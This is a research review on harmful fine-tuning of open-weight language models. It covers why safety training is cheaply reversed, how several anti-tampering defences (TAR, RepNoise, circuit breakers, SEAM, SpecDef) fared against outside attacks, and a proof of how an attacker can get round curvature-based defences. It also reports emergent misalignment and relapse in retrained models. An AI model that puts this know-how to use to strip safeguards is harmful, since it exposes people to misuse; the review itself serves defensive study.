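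The law covers only an early phase, while the weights are still close to the aligned model. The main proof assumes that the aligned model is already perfect at the safety skill, though Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough. It also treats training as a smooth flow and ignores the randomness of real gradient steps. If the initial gradient has a small component $\varepsilon$ in the sensitive subspace, the bound guarantees nothing before $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$. A more serious gap is that the error term in the theorem about safety loss grows with the cube of the distance moved, and early in training a term in $t^3$ can outweigh one in $t^4$. The quartic bound therefore requires a smaller error than the theorem guarantees.

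The experiments test other parts of the theory. In two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the estimated sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. The team then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated how far each weight change lay along these directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score mostly distinguished damaging datasets from benign ones. It failed on one set of 100 ordinary instructions, which raised the Llama model's harm grade from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm.

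Nobody measured the coupling or checked whether damage grows with $t^4$. LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics left the Llama model's harm grade almost unchanged, at 1.10, although Springer and colleagues call degradation unavoidable.

The law is also of little use for predicting the effects of deliberate attacks. Training on harmful examples directly targets safety behavior, so the gradients overlap with the sensitive directions from the first training step, and the loss immediately starts to grow with $t^2$.

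### A narrow basin

In *AsFT*, Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move a model's weights in different directions before it became unsafe. The alignment direction runs from the unaligned model's weights to the aligned model's, and the harmful direction is the change that harmful fine-tuning produces. The table gives these distances in relative units.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
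|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and steep in the other. When they penalised movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, the share of harmful answers fell from 17.6% to 4.0%. Penalising movement along the alignment direction did not have this benefit.

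The angle between the alignment and harmful fine-tuning directions is relevant to the contrast explanation. If harmful fine-tuning simply reversed alignment in the weights, the cosine similarity between these directions would be close to −1. In Llama 2 7B it was about 0.0006, whether the team used 10 harmful examples or 500. This is evidence against a simple reversal, but it does not show a special relationship, because almost any two unrelated directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular. An attack can still reverse behaviour, or move activations partly back along the reversion direction, without reversing the weight changes that alignment made.

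### When safety data resembles later data

If safety relies on the same parts of the model as other tasks, training on some tasks should disturb it more than training on others. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the disturbance depends on how similar the safety data is to the later data. They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus safety examples that were similar to a later task, dissimilar to it, or chosen at random. They measured similarity by comparing the activations the examples produced in a model without safety training.

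The later tasks were 100 harmless list-style examples, 100 harmful examples, a large set of general instructions and a set of dialogue summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from two Llama 2 models, with 5,000 safety examples or none.

| Model | Later training | No safety data | Similar | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 63.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7B | Lists | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
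| 7B | Harmful examples | 75.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| 7B | General instructions | 55.3 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B | Dialogue summaries | 55.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B | None | 71.0 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 13B | Lists | 77.3 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| 13B | Harmful examples | 82.3 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| 13B | General instructions | 49.7 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B | Dialogue summaries | 85.0 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

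Dissimilar safety data usually left the model safer than similar data. Hsiung and colleagues emphasise a gap of 10.33 percentage points in the 13B model trained on dialogue summaries. But the 13B models with similar safety data were already about six points more harmful on average before any later training, which may account for much of that gap. Most of the other gaps are below six points, and after harmful training the 7B model was safer with similar data. Fraser and colleagues saw differences of nine points from changing only the random seed, so the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

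Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data similar to the safety data activates the same internal pathways, so the new gradients change the weights that encode safety. They took the 7B model trained on 1,000 safety examples and fine-tuned it on harmful data. After five steps, the share of harmful answers had risen from about 21% to 73% with similar safety data and 70% with dissimilar data, so the attack worked quickly in both cases and similarity made only a small difference.

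The researchers advise developers to keep safety datasets private, because an attacker who had one could design later training data to resemble it. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the team varied the safety data to suit a known task and did not test an attacker who builds a task around published safety data. An attacker willing to use openly harmful examples has little need to match the safety data, since after training on such examples, every version of both models gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding out why one model resists an attack that breaks another. The finding is more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, which could compare a customer's data with its own safety data and pick the model least likely to be damaged.

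### What entanglement means for an attacker

Entanglement explains accidental damage better than it explains deliberate attacks. If safety and ability were inseparable, attackers could not remove a model's safety without also reducing its ability, which would protect the model. The *TamperBench* attacks, however, made every model highly harmful with little loss of ability, so any overlap between safety and ability did not protect these models.

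Shared machinery between safety and the rest of the model does not show that an aligned model is an easier starting point for harmful fine-tuning than its base model either, and the harm scores reported by Ponkshe and colleagues are evidence against that claim. After training on 4,000 harmful examples, the aligned Llama 2 7B scored 3.41, while its base model scored 4.27 with no harmful training. Four of the five models showed this pattern. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 2.12 after the attack, compared with 1.90 for its base model. The team did not fine-tune the base models on harmful data, so the comparison does not cover levels of harm above theirs. Up to those levels, alignment increased the amount of harmful training needed in all five models, because each aligned model started out less harmful than its base version.

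## Does earlier safety training lower the cost of harmful fine-tuning?

Researchers can test the starting-point claim, which is about whether a model has had any safety training, by leaving that training out. Testing the paradox that West and Aydin describe requires varying the amount of safety training. Researchers have run a few experiments of each kind, and the results are easy to misread.

### A steeper fall is not a lower cost

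An aligned model starts out safer than the same model without safety training. If harmful fine-tuning on the same number of examples brings both to about the same level of safety, the aligned model's safety falls more steeply, even though attacking it takes about as many examples.

Let $H_A(n)$ and $H_B(n)$ be the harmfulness of the aligned model and the comparison model after $n$ harmful examples. Suppose that both only rise during the attack and that $H_A(0) < H_B(0)$. If the aligned model reaches harm level $h$ with fewer examples than the comparison model, the comparison model is still below $h$ at that point. The aligned model started out less harmful and is now more harmful, so the curves must have crossed. Conversely, if the aligned model is ever the more harmful of the two, it reached that level of harm with fewer examples.

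The harmfulness scores below are invented and range from 0 to 100. They show one comparison model and two possible outcomes for an aligned model.

| Harmful examples | No safety training | Aligned, curves do not cross | Aligned, curves cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| 20 | 56 | 48 | 60 |
| 50 | 62 | 60 | 72 |
| 100 | 65 | 64 | 78 |

If the curves don't cross, the aligned model needs more examples than the comparison model to reach any given score, even though its score rises by 59 points and the comparison model's by only 25. For instance, it needs 50 examples to reach a score of 60, while the comparison model needs about 40. If the curves cross, the aligned model needs 20 examples to reach 60. Even then, the starting-point claim holds only above a score of about 55, where the curves meet. Reaching a score of 50 still takes fewer examples with the comparison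 model (10 against 16).

### More safety data, faster loss

Ji and colleagues report that models with more safety training started out safer but became more harmful than the others after training on unsafe answers. In their rebound experiment, they trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from a public collection of questions. They then trained each model on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 unsafe answers from the same collection. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to new questions, and the team averaged the scores. They also ran a version without safety content, in which the models learned to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

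In both versions, the models with more positive training did better at first, but they lost their advantage after a small amount of negative training and ended up worse than the models with less positive training. The decline then slowed and levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pre-trained state again.

This is the best evidence for the paradox, because the safer models fell faster and also ended below the others. It is weaker evidence for the starting-point claim, since every model in the comparison had at least 1,000 safe examples. The results also appear as curves rather than a table of scores, so it is hard to judge whether the final gaps are larger than chance would produce.

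The team's explanation is that all the models are returning to the same pre-trained behaviour. If so, their curves should meet there. This does not explain why the curves cross, with the model that started furthest away going past the rest.

The harm score may have risen for a simpler reason. The models were base models, which are poor at answering questions, so the safe examples taught them to answer questions as well as to answer safely. Practice on 10,000 answers may have made them better at writing the unsafe answers that came next, and more competent answers would raise the average harm score. The film-review version has the same weakness, since positive reviews also teach a model how to write reviews. A control group trained on the same number of neutral answers would have separated the effect of safety training from the effect of practice.

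To see what makes rebound stronger, Ji and colleagues also compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and copies of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. Larger models and those with more pre-training lost their trained behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. Each curve averages over all four amounts of positive training, so we can learn little from these tests about the effect of safety data. The results are consistent with the view that pre-training pulls a model back toward its pre-trained behaviour, although a larger model may also learn faster from any data, harmful or not.

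### Back to the baseline, whatever the depth

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a different result. They first gave two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, brief ordinary instruction training so that safety training would not also have to teach them to answer questions. They then trained the models on safe answers for varying numbers of steps, up to 1,024, and reversed this training with unsafe answers. They measured the share of safe answers to 1,000 harmful requests, averaged over three random seeds.

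Every model quickly returned to roughly the score it had before safety training, however long that training had lasted. More safety training therefore gave no lasting protection, but it did not make the model less safe. The aligned models still took more harmful fine-tuning to reach the baseline level of harm, since the model without safety training starts there.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why only one found a crossing. Ji and colleagues varied the number of safe examples, while Huang and colleagues varied the length of training on a fixed pool of 8,192. Huang and colleagues also used safe answers written by another language model, because base models had learned the human-written ones from the collection Ji and colleagues used poorly and inconsistently. Finally, one experiment measured the share of safe answers and the other an average harm score, which can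 rise even when that share stays the same, because unsafe answers can become more severe or more detailed.

They found that models lose safety more slowly after training on varied answers. This goes against the paradox, because those models had also become safer. The models' higher starting level of safety cannot explain the result, since the team compared how fast models lost safety at matched levels of safety.

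Misaligned models were just as unstable. The team trained models on bad advice until they gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and a few steps of training on good advice then removed most of the misalignment. The fast loss of safety therefore doesn't prove that safety training makes later harmful fine-tuning easier, since the effects of harmful training can be reversed just as quickly. It seems more likely that a short course of fine-tuning is easy to undo whatever it teaches.

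### What models relearn quickly

Some effect of the earlier training remains after reversal, though. Huang and colleagues added a third stage in which they trained the reversed models on the original data again. To make the comparison fair, they checked each model step by step during reversal and picked the copy whose score was closest to its score before any safety training. The scores had to match within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews, and within three points for misalignment, which they tested with only 44 questions.

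Models with a longer first stage relearned that stage's behaviour faster in the third stage, even though all the models started the third stage behaving nearly the same. This held for safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and bad advice. Huang and colleagues call it the "rehearsal priming effect". The bad-advice case is the worrying one, because a model that has been misaligned and then repaired can become misaligned again within a few steps. This happens because the bad answers remain slightly more probable after repair, even though the models behave as they did at the start. The models gave a typical token of those answers a probability of about 10% before any training on bad advice, and between 11% and 15% after misalignment and repair.

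Huang and colleagues found that earlier training made later training on the same kind of data faster, for both safety data and harmful data. A model's history can therefore make an attack faster, but the starting-point claim requires a different effect, in which safety training makes later *harmful* training faster.

The effect may still matter for ordinary aligned models. Suppose a developer first trains a model to help with every request and adds refusals afterwards. An attacker who later fine-tunes it on compliant answers is returning it to behaviour it has already learned, so the attack would need little fine-tuning. The earlier training in compliance would be responsible for this, and leaving out the refusals would not have made the model any harder to misuse.

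Both rebound experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how models trained on preferences would behave. Preference training shows a model good and bad answers side by side, which may teach it a sharper contrast between them.

### Models with and without safety training

In *Vaccine*, a separate project on defending models, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) tested the starting-point claim more directly. They trained one copy of the base Llama 2 7B on safe answers and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned both to label the sentiment of short texts, using data that contained a varying share of harmful examples. Whenever the data included harmful examples, the safety-trained copy's final harm score was more than 30% lower than the other's.

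When the data contained no harmful examples, the order reversed and the copy without safety training was less harmful. This probably reflects a lack of ability more than good behaviour. A base model that has only learned to label sentiment may answer a dangerous question with a label or with nothing useful.

Huang, Hu and Liu also measured how far each copy's activations moved during the second round of training. The safety-trained copy's activations moved further, and its fit to the safe answers got worse as the share of harmful data grew. Judged by how far its activations moved, it was the more fragile model, but it was still safer at the end. A survey from the same group, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), describes the safety-trained model in this kind of comparison as only "slightly resistant", with resistance that breaks down once the share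 of harmful data is high enough.

The experiment by Hsiung and colleagues on similar and dissimilar safety data has a better control, because the models without safety data were trained on the same ordinary conversations as the others. After training on 100 harmful examples, the 7B model without safety data gave harmful answers 12 percentage points more often than before, while the version trained on 5,000 randomly chosen safety examples gave them 60 points more often. The safety-trained version was still less harmful after the attack, as it was in all six comparisons across two model sizes and three kinds of safety data.

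Some of those gaps are under two points, too small to mean much alone. The measurements also come from a single stage of the attack, and the curves might cross after more training. But the aligned models had already lost most of their safety by then, so if safety training gave an attacker a large advantage, some sign of it should have appeared.

OpenAI's comparison of safety-trained and "helpful-only" models provides similar evidence for emergent misalignment. The helpful-only models never ended up clearly less misaligned than the safety-trained ones, and after reinforcement learning they were more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers. A safety-trained model seldom gives the bad answers that the training is meant to reward, which would slow the training.

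Their reinforcement-learning result has two limitations. The team kept the latest sufficiently coherent version from each run, so the models they compared may have had different amounts of training. The helpful-only version of o3-mini, which was supposed to be free of refusals, also still refused requests in some areas.

### Base and post-trained models in TamperBench

*TamperBench* makes a broader comparison, with much stronger attacks. The 21 models that Hossain and colleagues attacked include base and post-trained versions of the same models in several sizes. (Post-training covers everything after pre-training, including training in helpfulness and safety.) Of the nine attacks, six fine-tune on harmful examples, two fine-tune on harmless text, and one disturbs the model's internal states without changing its weights. For the other attacks, the team searched for the best settings over 40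 trials, with a limit on how much ability the model could lose. The attack on internal states took too much compute to repeat, so they ran it with a single fixed setting.

The search matters when comparing models because a single fine-tuning recipe may suit one model but not another, which could make the second look resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

The table gives average harmfulness after the malicious attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores come from the smaller of the team's two automatic judges, which has figures for every size.

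| Model | Base version | Post-trained version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

After the attacks, every post-trained Qwen3 model was less harmful than its base version, while every post-trained Llama 3 model was more harmful than its base version. The other judge, GPT-4o-mini with a written scoring guide, gave higher scores but showed the same pattern. It scored the post-trained Qwen3 4B at 0.76 and its base version at 0.84. For the single worst attack, the scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89.

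After the attacks, the Llama models that Meta had given a good deal of safety training were more harmful than their base versions. Taken alone, this result would support the starting-point claim, but most of the difference is in the quality of the answers, which the judge's scoring guide separates from refusal. Both versions of the 8B model refused 10% of the time, and the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. At 1B, the post-trained model refused less often than the base model (12% against 20%), and its answers were also more specific (4.71 out of 5 against 4.33).

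Hossain and colleagues read a small sample of answers themselves. Before the attack, the Llama 1B base model continued the request instead of replying in nine of ten cases. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, it still did so in two of ten. The post-trained 8B model replied directly all ten times after the same attack, while the 8B base model did so in five of nine. Post-training had taught the post-trained models to follow instructions, and they kept that skill when they lost their refusals. The skill helps an attacker, but it would help just as much if the developer had taught it without any safety training.

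The Qwen3 comparison is also flawed. The base version of Qwen3 4B refused four of the ten harmful requests in the sample before any attack, so it is a poor stand-in for a model without safety training. Huang and colleagues excluded Qwen3 8B from their safety tests because, they state, its base release already incorporates safety alignment. Half of the post-trained 4B model's ten answers were incoherent before the attack, which suggests that something about the test format did not suit it. This may also have lowered its harm scores after the attack.

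In both families the gap at 8B is only 0.03, and with a single search per pairing it could easily be due to chance. *TamperBench* also measures how harmful a model can become, not how much fine-tuning that takes. Hossain and colleagues treat the average over attacks as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need, but two models with the same average could still need very different amounts of data. The trials varied in length, so the same searches might show the shortest attack that takes each model past a given score, which would bear directly on the starting-point claim.

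### What the four explanations predict

The four explanations for cheap reversal differ in what they lead one to expect from these experiments.

| Explanation | Does reversal pass the base model's level? | Does deeper safety training help? | Is the damage specific to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Yes, and safety training makes it easier | No, it helps the attacker | Yes |
| Reversion | No, the pull ends there | Not for long, as the model returns to the same place | No, other trained habits fade too |
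| Shallowness | Only with as much further training as the base model would need | Yes, if it covers later tokens and varied answers | Yes, the abilities underneath survive |
| Entanglement | No clear prediction | Only if later training leaves the shared weights alone | No, other abilities change too |

With enough harmful data, an attacker can make any model more harmful than its base version, so the second column is about whether safety training makes this easier. The crossing that Ji and colleagues report would fit the contrast explanation. The reversion and shallowness explanations better fit the return to baseline in the later experiment and the comparison by Hsiung and colleagues, in which models with safety training stayed less harmful.

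Whether deeper safety training helps depends largely on what "deeper" means. Longer training on the same answers gave no lasting protection, but training on more varied answers did, and so did training a model to recover from a harmful opening. These results would be expected if ordinary safety training is too narrow, and they fit Qi and colleagues' 2023 judgement that such training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

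The answer in the last column is mixed. *TamperBench* confirms that attackers can remove refusals with little loss of a model's knowledge and reasoning, so the damage from a well-chosen attack is fairly specific. But the process behind that damage isn't specific to safety, since models lose a tendency to write positive film reviews or give bad advice in much the same way. Other abilities probably survive an attack because nothing in the attacker's data works against them, not because safety is stored in a separate part of the model.

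The contrast explanation is the weakest of the four overall. It alone predicts that aligned models take less fine-tuning to make harmful, and the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment without a neutral control. It could still be right about preference training, or about levels of harm higher than these tests reached.

### An experiment that could decide

A proper test would start from one base model that rarely refuses anything, which rules out some recent releases. Every copy would get the same helpfulness training. Some copies would then get different amounts of safety training, and others would get matching amounts of neutral training, so that the effect of practice in answering questions isn't mistaken for an effect of safety training. Half of the safety-trained copies would learn by imitation and half from preference pairs, because the contrast argument is strongest for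 pairs.

The researchers would attack every copy with several different numbers of harmful examples, from a handful to thousands, and search equally hard for the best attack at each number. They would record refusals, the quality of harmful answers and general ability separately. For each level of harm that all the copies start below, they would report the fewest examples needed to reach it. The starting-point claim predicts that the safety-trained copies will need fewer examples than the others, and the paradox predicts that the copies with the most safety training will need the fewest.

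Chance variation determines how many repetitions this would take. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, five runs of one recipe differed by nine percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation $s$ of roughly four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs per model. With $s = 4$, a difference of ten points takes about three runs and a difference of three points about 28. A large effect would therefore show up quickly. An effect as small as the gaps at 8B in *TamperBench* would take dozens of runs to confirm, and it would make little practical difference to an attacker who already needs only a few dollars.

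Researchers could also use the same study to test the mechanism. Before attacking each copy, they could measure its separation between acceptable and unacceptable responses, then check whether the copies with the sharpest separation took the least fine-tuning to reverse. They could also use Huang and colleagues' matching method, which is to reverse a safety-trained copy until it behaves like one that never had safety training, then continue the harmful training on both. Any later difference in speed would come from what safety training had left behind, since both copies would start from the same behavior.

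## Can training make harmful fine-tuning expensive?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't repair the copies that other people download, so any protection against harmful fine-tuning has to be in the weights at release. The attacker then decides how long to train and on what data. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods that should make an attack take far more effort or leave the attacker with a useless model.

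*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of these defences into two groups. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, and each defence mainly tries to prevent one of the two. Anchoring defences are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but are meant to ruin the model's other abilities in the process.

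### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known anchoring defence, tampering attack resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then runs a loop within a loop. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how safe the attacked copy still is, and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would have done less damage. The whole procedure minimises

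$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack drawn from a set, and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low if the original keeps its ordinary abilities. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between these two losses.

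It would take too much computing power to calculate exactly how a change to the original weights would alter the result of a long attack. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift, $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta$, and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original weights.

The choice of $L_{\text{safe}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's own loss, it learned to raise that loss sharply for the first few steps of the attack, after which the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Training the attacked copy to have high entropy on the restricted subject eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

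The team tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many unlike the ones in training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps.

TAR mainly addresses the reversion explanation, because it aims to find weights from which harmful training does not quickly restore the old behaviour. Booster, a related method that needs less compute, simulates a single harmful training step and penalises the model for how much that step lowers the loss on harmful answers.

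### Changing the internal states

Representation noising (RepNoise) makes the activations that go with harmful answers look like random noise. In simplified form, its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{align}} - \beta L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha R.$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the model safe and useful, the minus sign makes training raise the loss on harmful answers, and $R$ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from noise. If this works, the gradients from an attacker's examples have little structure to build on. RepNoise addresses the contrast explanation by removing the distinct representation of harmful content that an attacker would otherwise use.

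Circuit breakers alter the activations associated with harmful output, pushing them away from their original values so that a harmful answer breaks down partway through. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training in whichever direction makes the model behave worst, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. Researchers developed both methods mainly to defend against attacks that don't change the weights. Both address the shallowness explanation because they can take effect at any point in an answer, not only in its opening words.

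Huang, Hu and Liu's defence, Vaccine, also trains on refusals while disturbing the activations. This could help if the entanglement explanation is right, because refusals that survive small shifts during safety training may also survive the shifts that later fine-tuning causes.

### Models that break when someone tampers with them

Attackers can remove an ordinary model's refusals with little loss of ability. Self-destruction defences try to prevent this by tying safety and ability together.

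CTRAP does this by simulating one harmful training step and then training the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that replacing those answers with harmful ones should also damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), works on the gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. A harmful training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the ordinary loss by about

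$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_c.$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, ordinary ability stays the same. SEAM trains them to point in opposite directions, so $g_h \cdot g_c$ is negative and each harmful step raises the ordinary loss. For gradients of length 1 with a cosine similarity of −0.8, a step of size 0.01 raises it by about 0.008. The formula holds only near the released weights. Once fine-tuning has moved the weights some distance, both gradients have changed, and SEAM is no longer running to keep them opposed.

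### What outside testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, changes as small as a different random seed, training code or prompt template overturned conclusions from the original papers. Qi and colleagues warned that such defences are so hard to evaluate that a test can easily make them look more durable than they are.

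In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues compare developers' claims with outside tests. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods withstand several hundred gradient steps. A step usually uses several examples. At eight per step, 300 steps use 2,400 examples, so the gap is smaller than it first appears, but it is still wide for claims of tens of thousands. Methods that survived repeated fine-tuning tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency substantially.

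In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues attacked five versions of Llama 3 8B hardened with defences including TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Each became highly harmful under at least one attack. The researchers used the weights that each defence's creators had published, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain the results.

TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing. Eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Because worse answers also get lower harmfulness scores, some of TAR's apparent resistance may be lost ability.

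The team also applied seven defences themselves, to three models each. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine), cut the Llama models' test scores to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four others, including Booster and SDD, changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two.

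An attacker can also train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by applying six defences to four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each defended model on the same harmful data for up to 3,375 steps, at three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each step). All 72 runs made the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

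CTRAP was supposed to ruin the abilities of attacked models, but an attacker would still have ended up with a usable version of one model, Zephyr. Its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its average score on four ability tests fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

One defence, VAA, did hold on Zephyr, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. It disturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. However, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 for ability at release, against 0.664 for the undefended version. On Qwen3, harm rose despite VAA, but ability fell during the attack from 0.455 to 0.255, which is probably close to the score from guessing. VAA, an anchoring defence, thus came closer to causing self-destruction on Qwen3 than CTRAP had on Zephyr.

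Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defences mean little. The six defences also did not include TAR or RepNoise.

### How fast can an attacker train?

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and found that the learning rate largely determined whether a defence appeared to work. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The team counted the training steps that versions of Llama 3.1 8B, altered to give worse answers about weapons-relevant biology, needed to score 60% on a multiple-choice test of that subject. The table shows average step counts over three runs, with each learning rate given as a multiple of the lowest one tested.

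| Model | Score at start | Slowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | not in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the slowest rate, TAR lasted all 510 steps, and the model's score rose only to 31%. At ten times that rate, TAR failed after about 66 steps. RepNoise also lasted 510 steps at the slowest rate, but by then the score was 47%, about where the undefended model had started, so RepNoise had lost most of its effect.

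TAR still gave some protection at the faster rates, where the attack took three to seven times as many steps as on the undefended model. Part of that delay comes from TAR's lower starting score. Even with the delay, the attack took very few steps, because it needs so few on the undefended model.

Rosati and colleagues explain such delays by the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is shaped like a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the goal. A long step overshoots the floor and lands higher up the opposite side, and each further long step overshoots by more. Only short steps are stable, and they make slow progress along the floor.

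A loss with two weights shows the size of the effect:

$$f(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L a^2 + b^2\right).$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $a$ by $1 - \eta L$ and $b$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/L$, $a$ grows with every step and training diverges. When the curvature $L$ is 10, the largest stable step is 0.2, and $b$ halves in about three steps. When $L$ is 10,000, the largest stable step is 0.0002, and $b$ takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

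Better training methods soften this relationship but do not remove it. For a well-behaved loss, the best guarantee for any method that uses only gradients is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 L d^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $d$ is the distance from the starting weights to a solution and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. A hundredfold rise in $L$ multiplies this by about ten.

A defender could also try to increase the distance $d$, but a pre-trained model's weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to move them further away have worked badly. Trapping the attacker's training in a region of high loss is no easier, because such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find, so curvature is the remaining option of the three.

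The team's own method, SpecDef, multiplies the strongest components of a few weight matrices by a very large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model's answers barely change, and its scores on standard tests moved by no more than one point. But the curvature becomes so high that any training step small enough to be stable is lost to rounding and leaves the weights unchanged. With a factor of 10,000, every attempt to retrain the biology knowledge diverged, whatever the learning rate.

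SpecDef has two drawbacks even without an expert attacker. A factor that is too small can speed up an attack, because it makes the gradients larger without making training diverge. A factor large enough to stop an attack also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and the freedom to fine-tune is a large part of why people want open weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cites later work on curvature control for particular kinds of data, which might avoid the second problem.

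### A limit on slowing the attacker

Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can get round it. The attacker ends up training a larger model, at a cost that grows in proportion to its size. If the defender has raised the largest component of the weight matrices to $M$, a model $k$ times as large is enough to bring it down to

$$M^{1/k}.$$

This relationship favours the attacker, because raising $M$ from a thousand to a million squares the strength of the defence but only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs.

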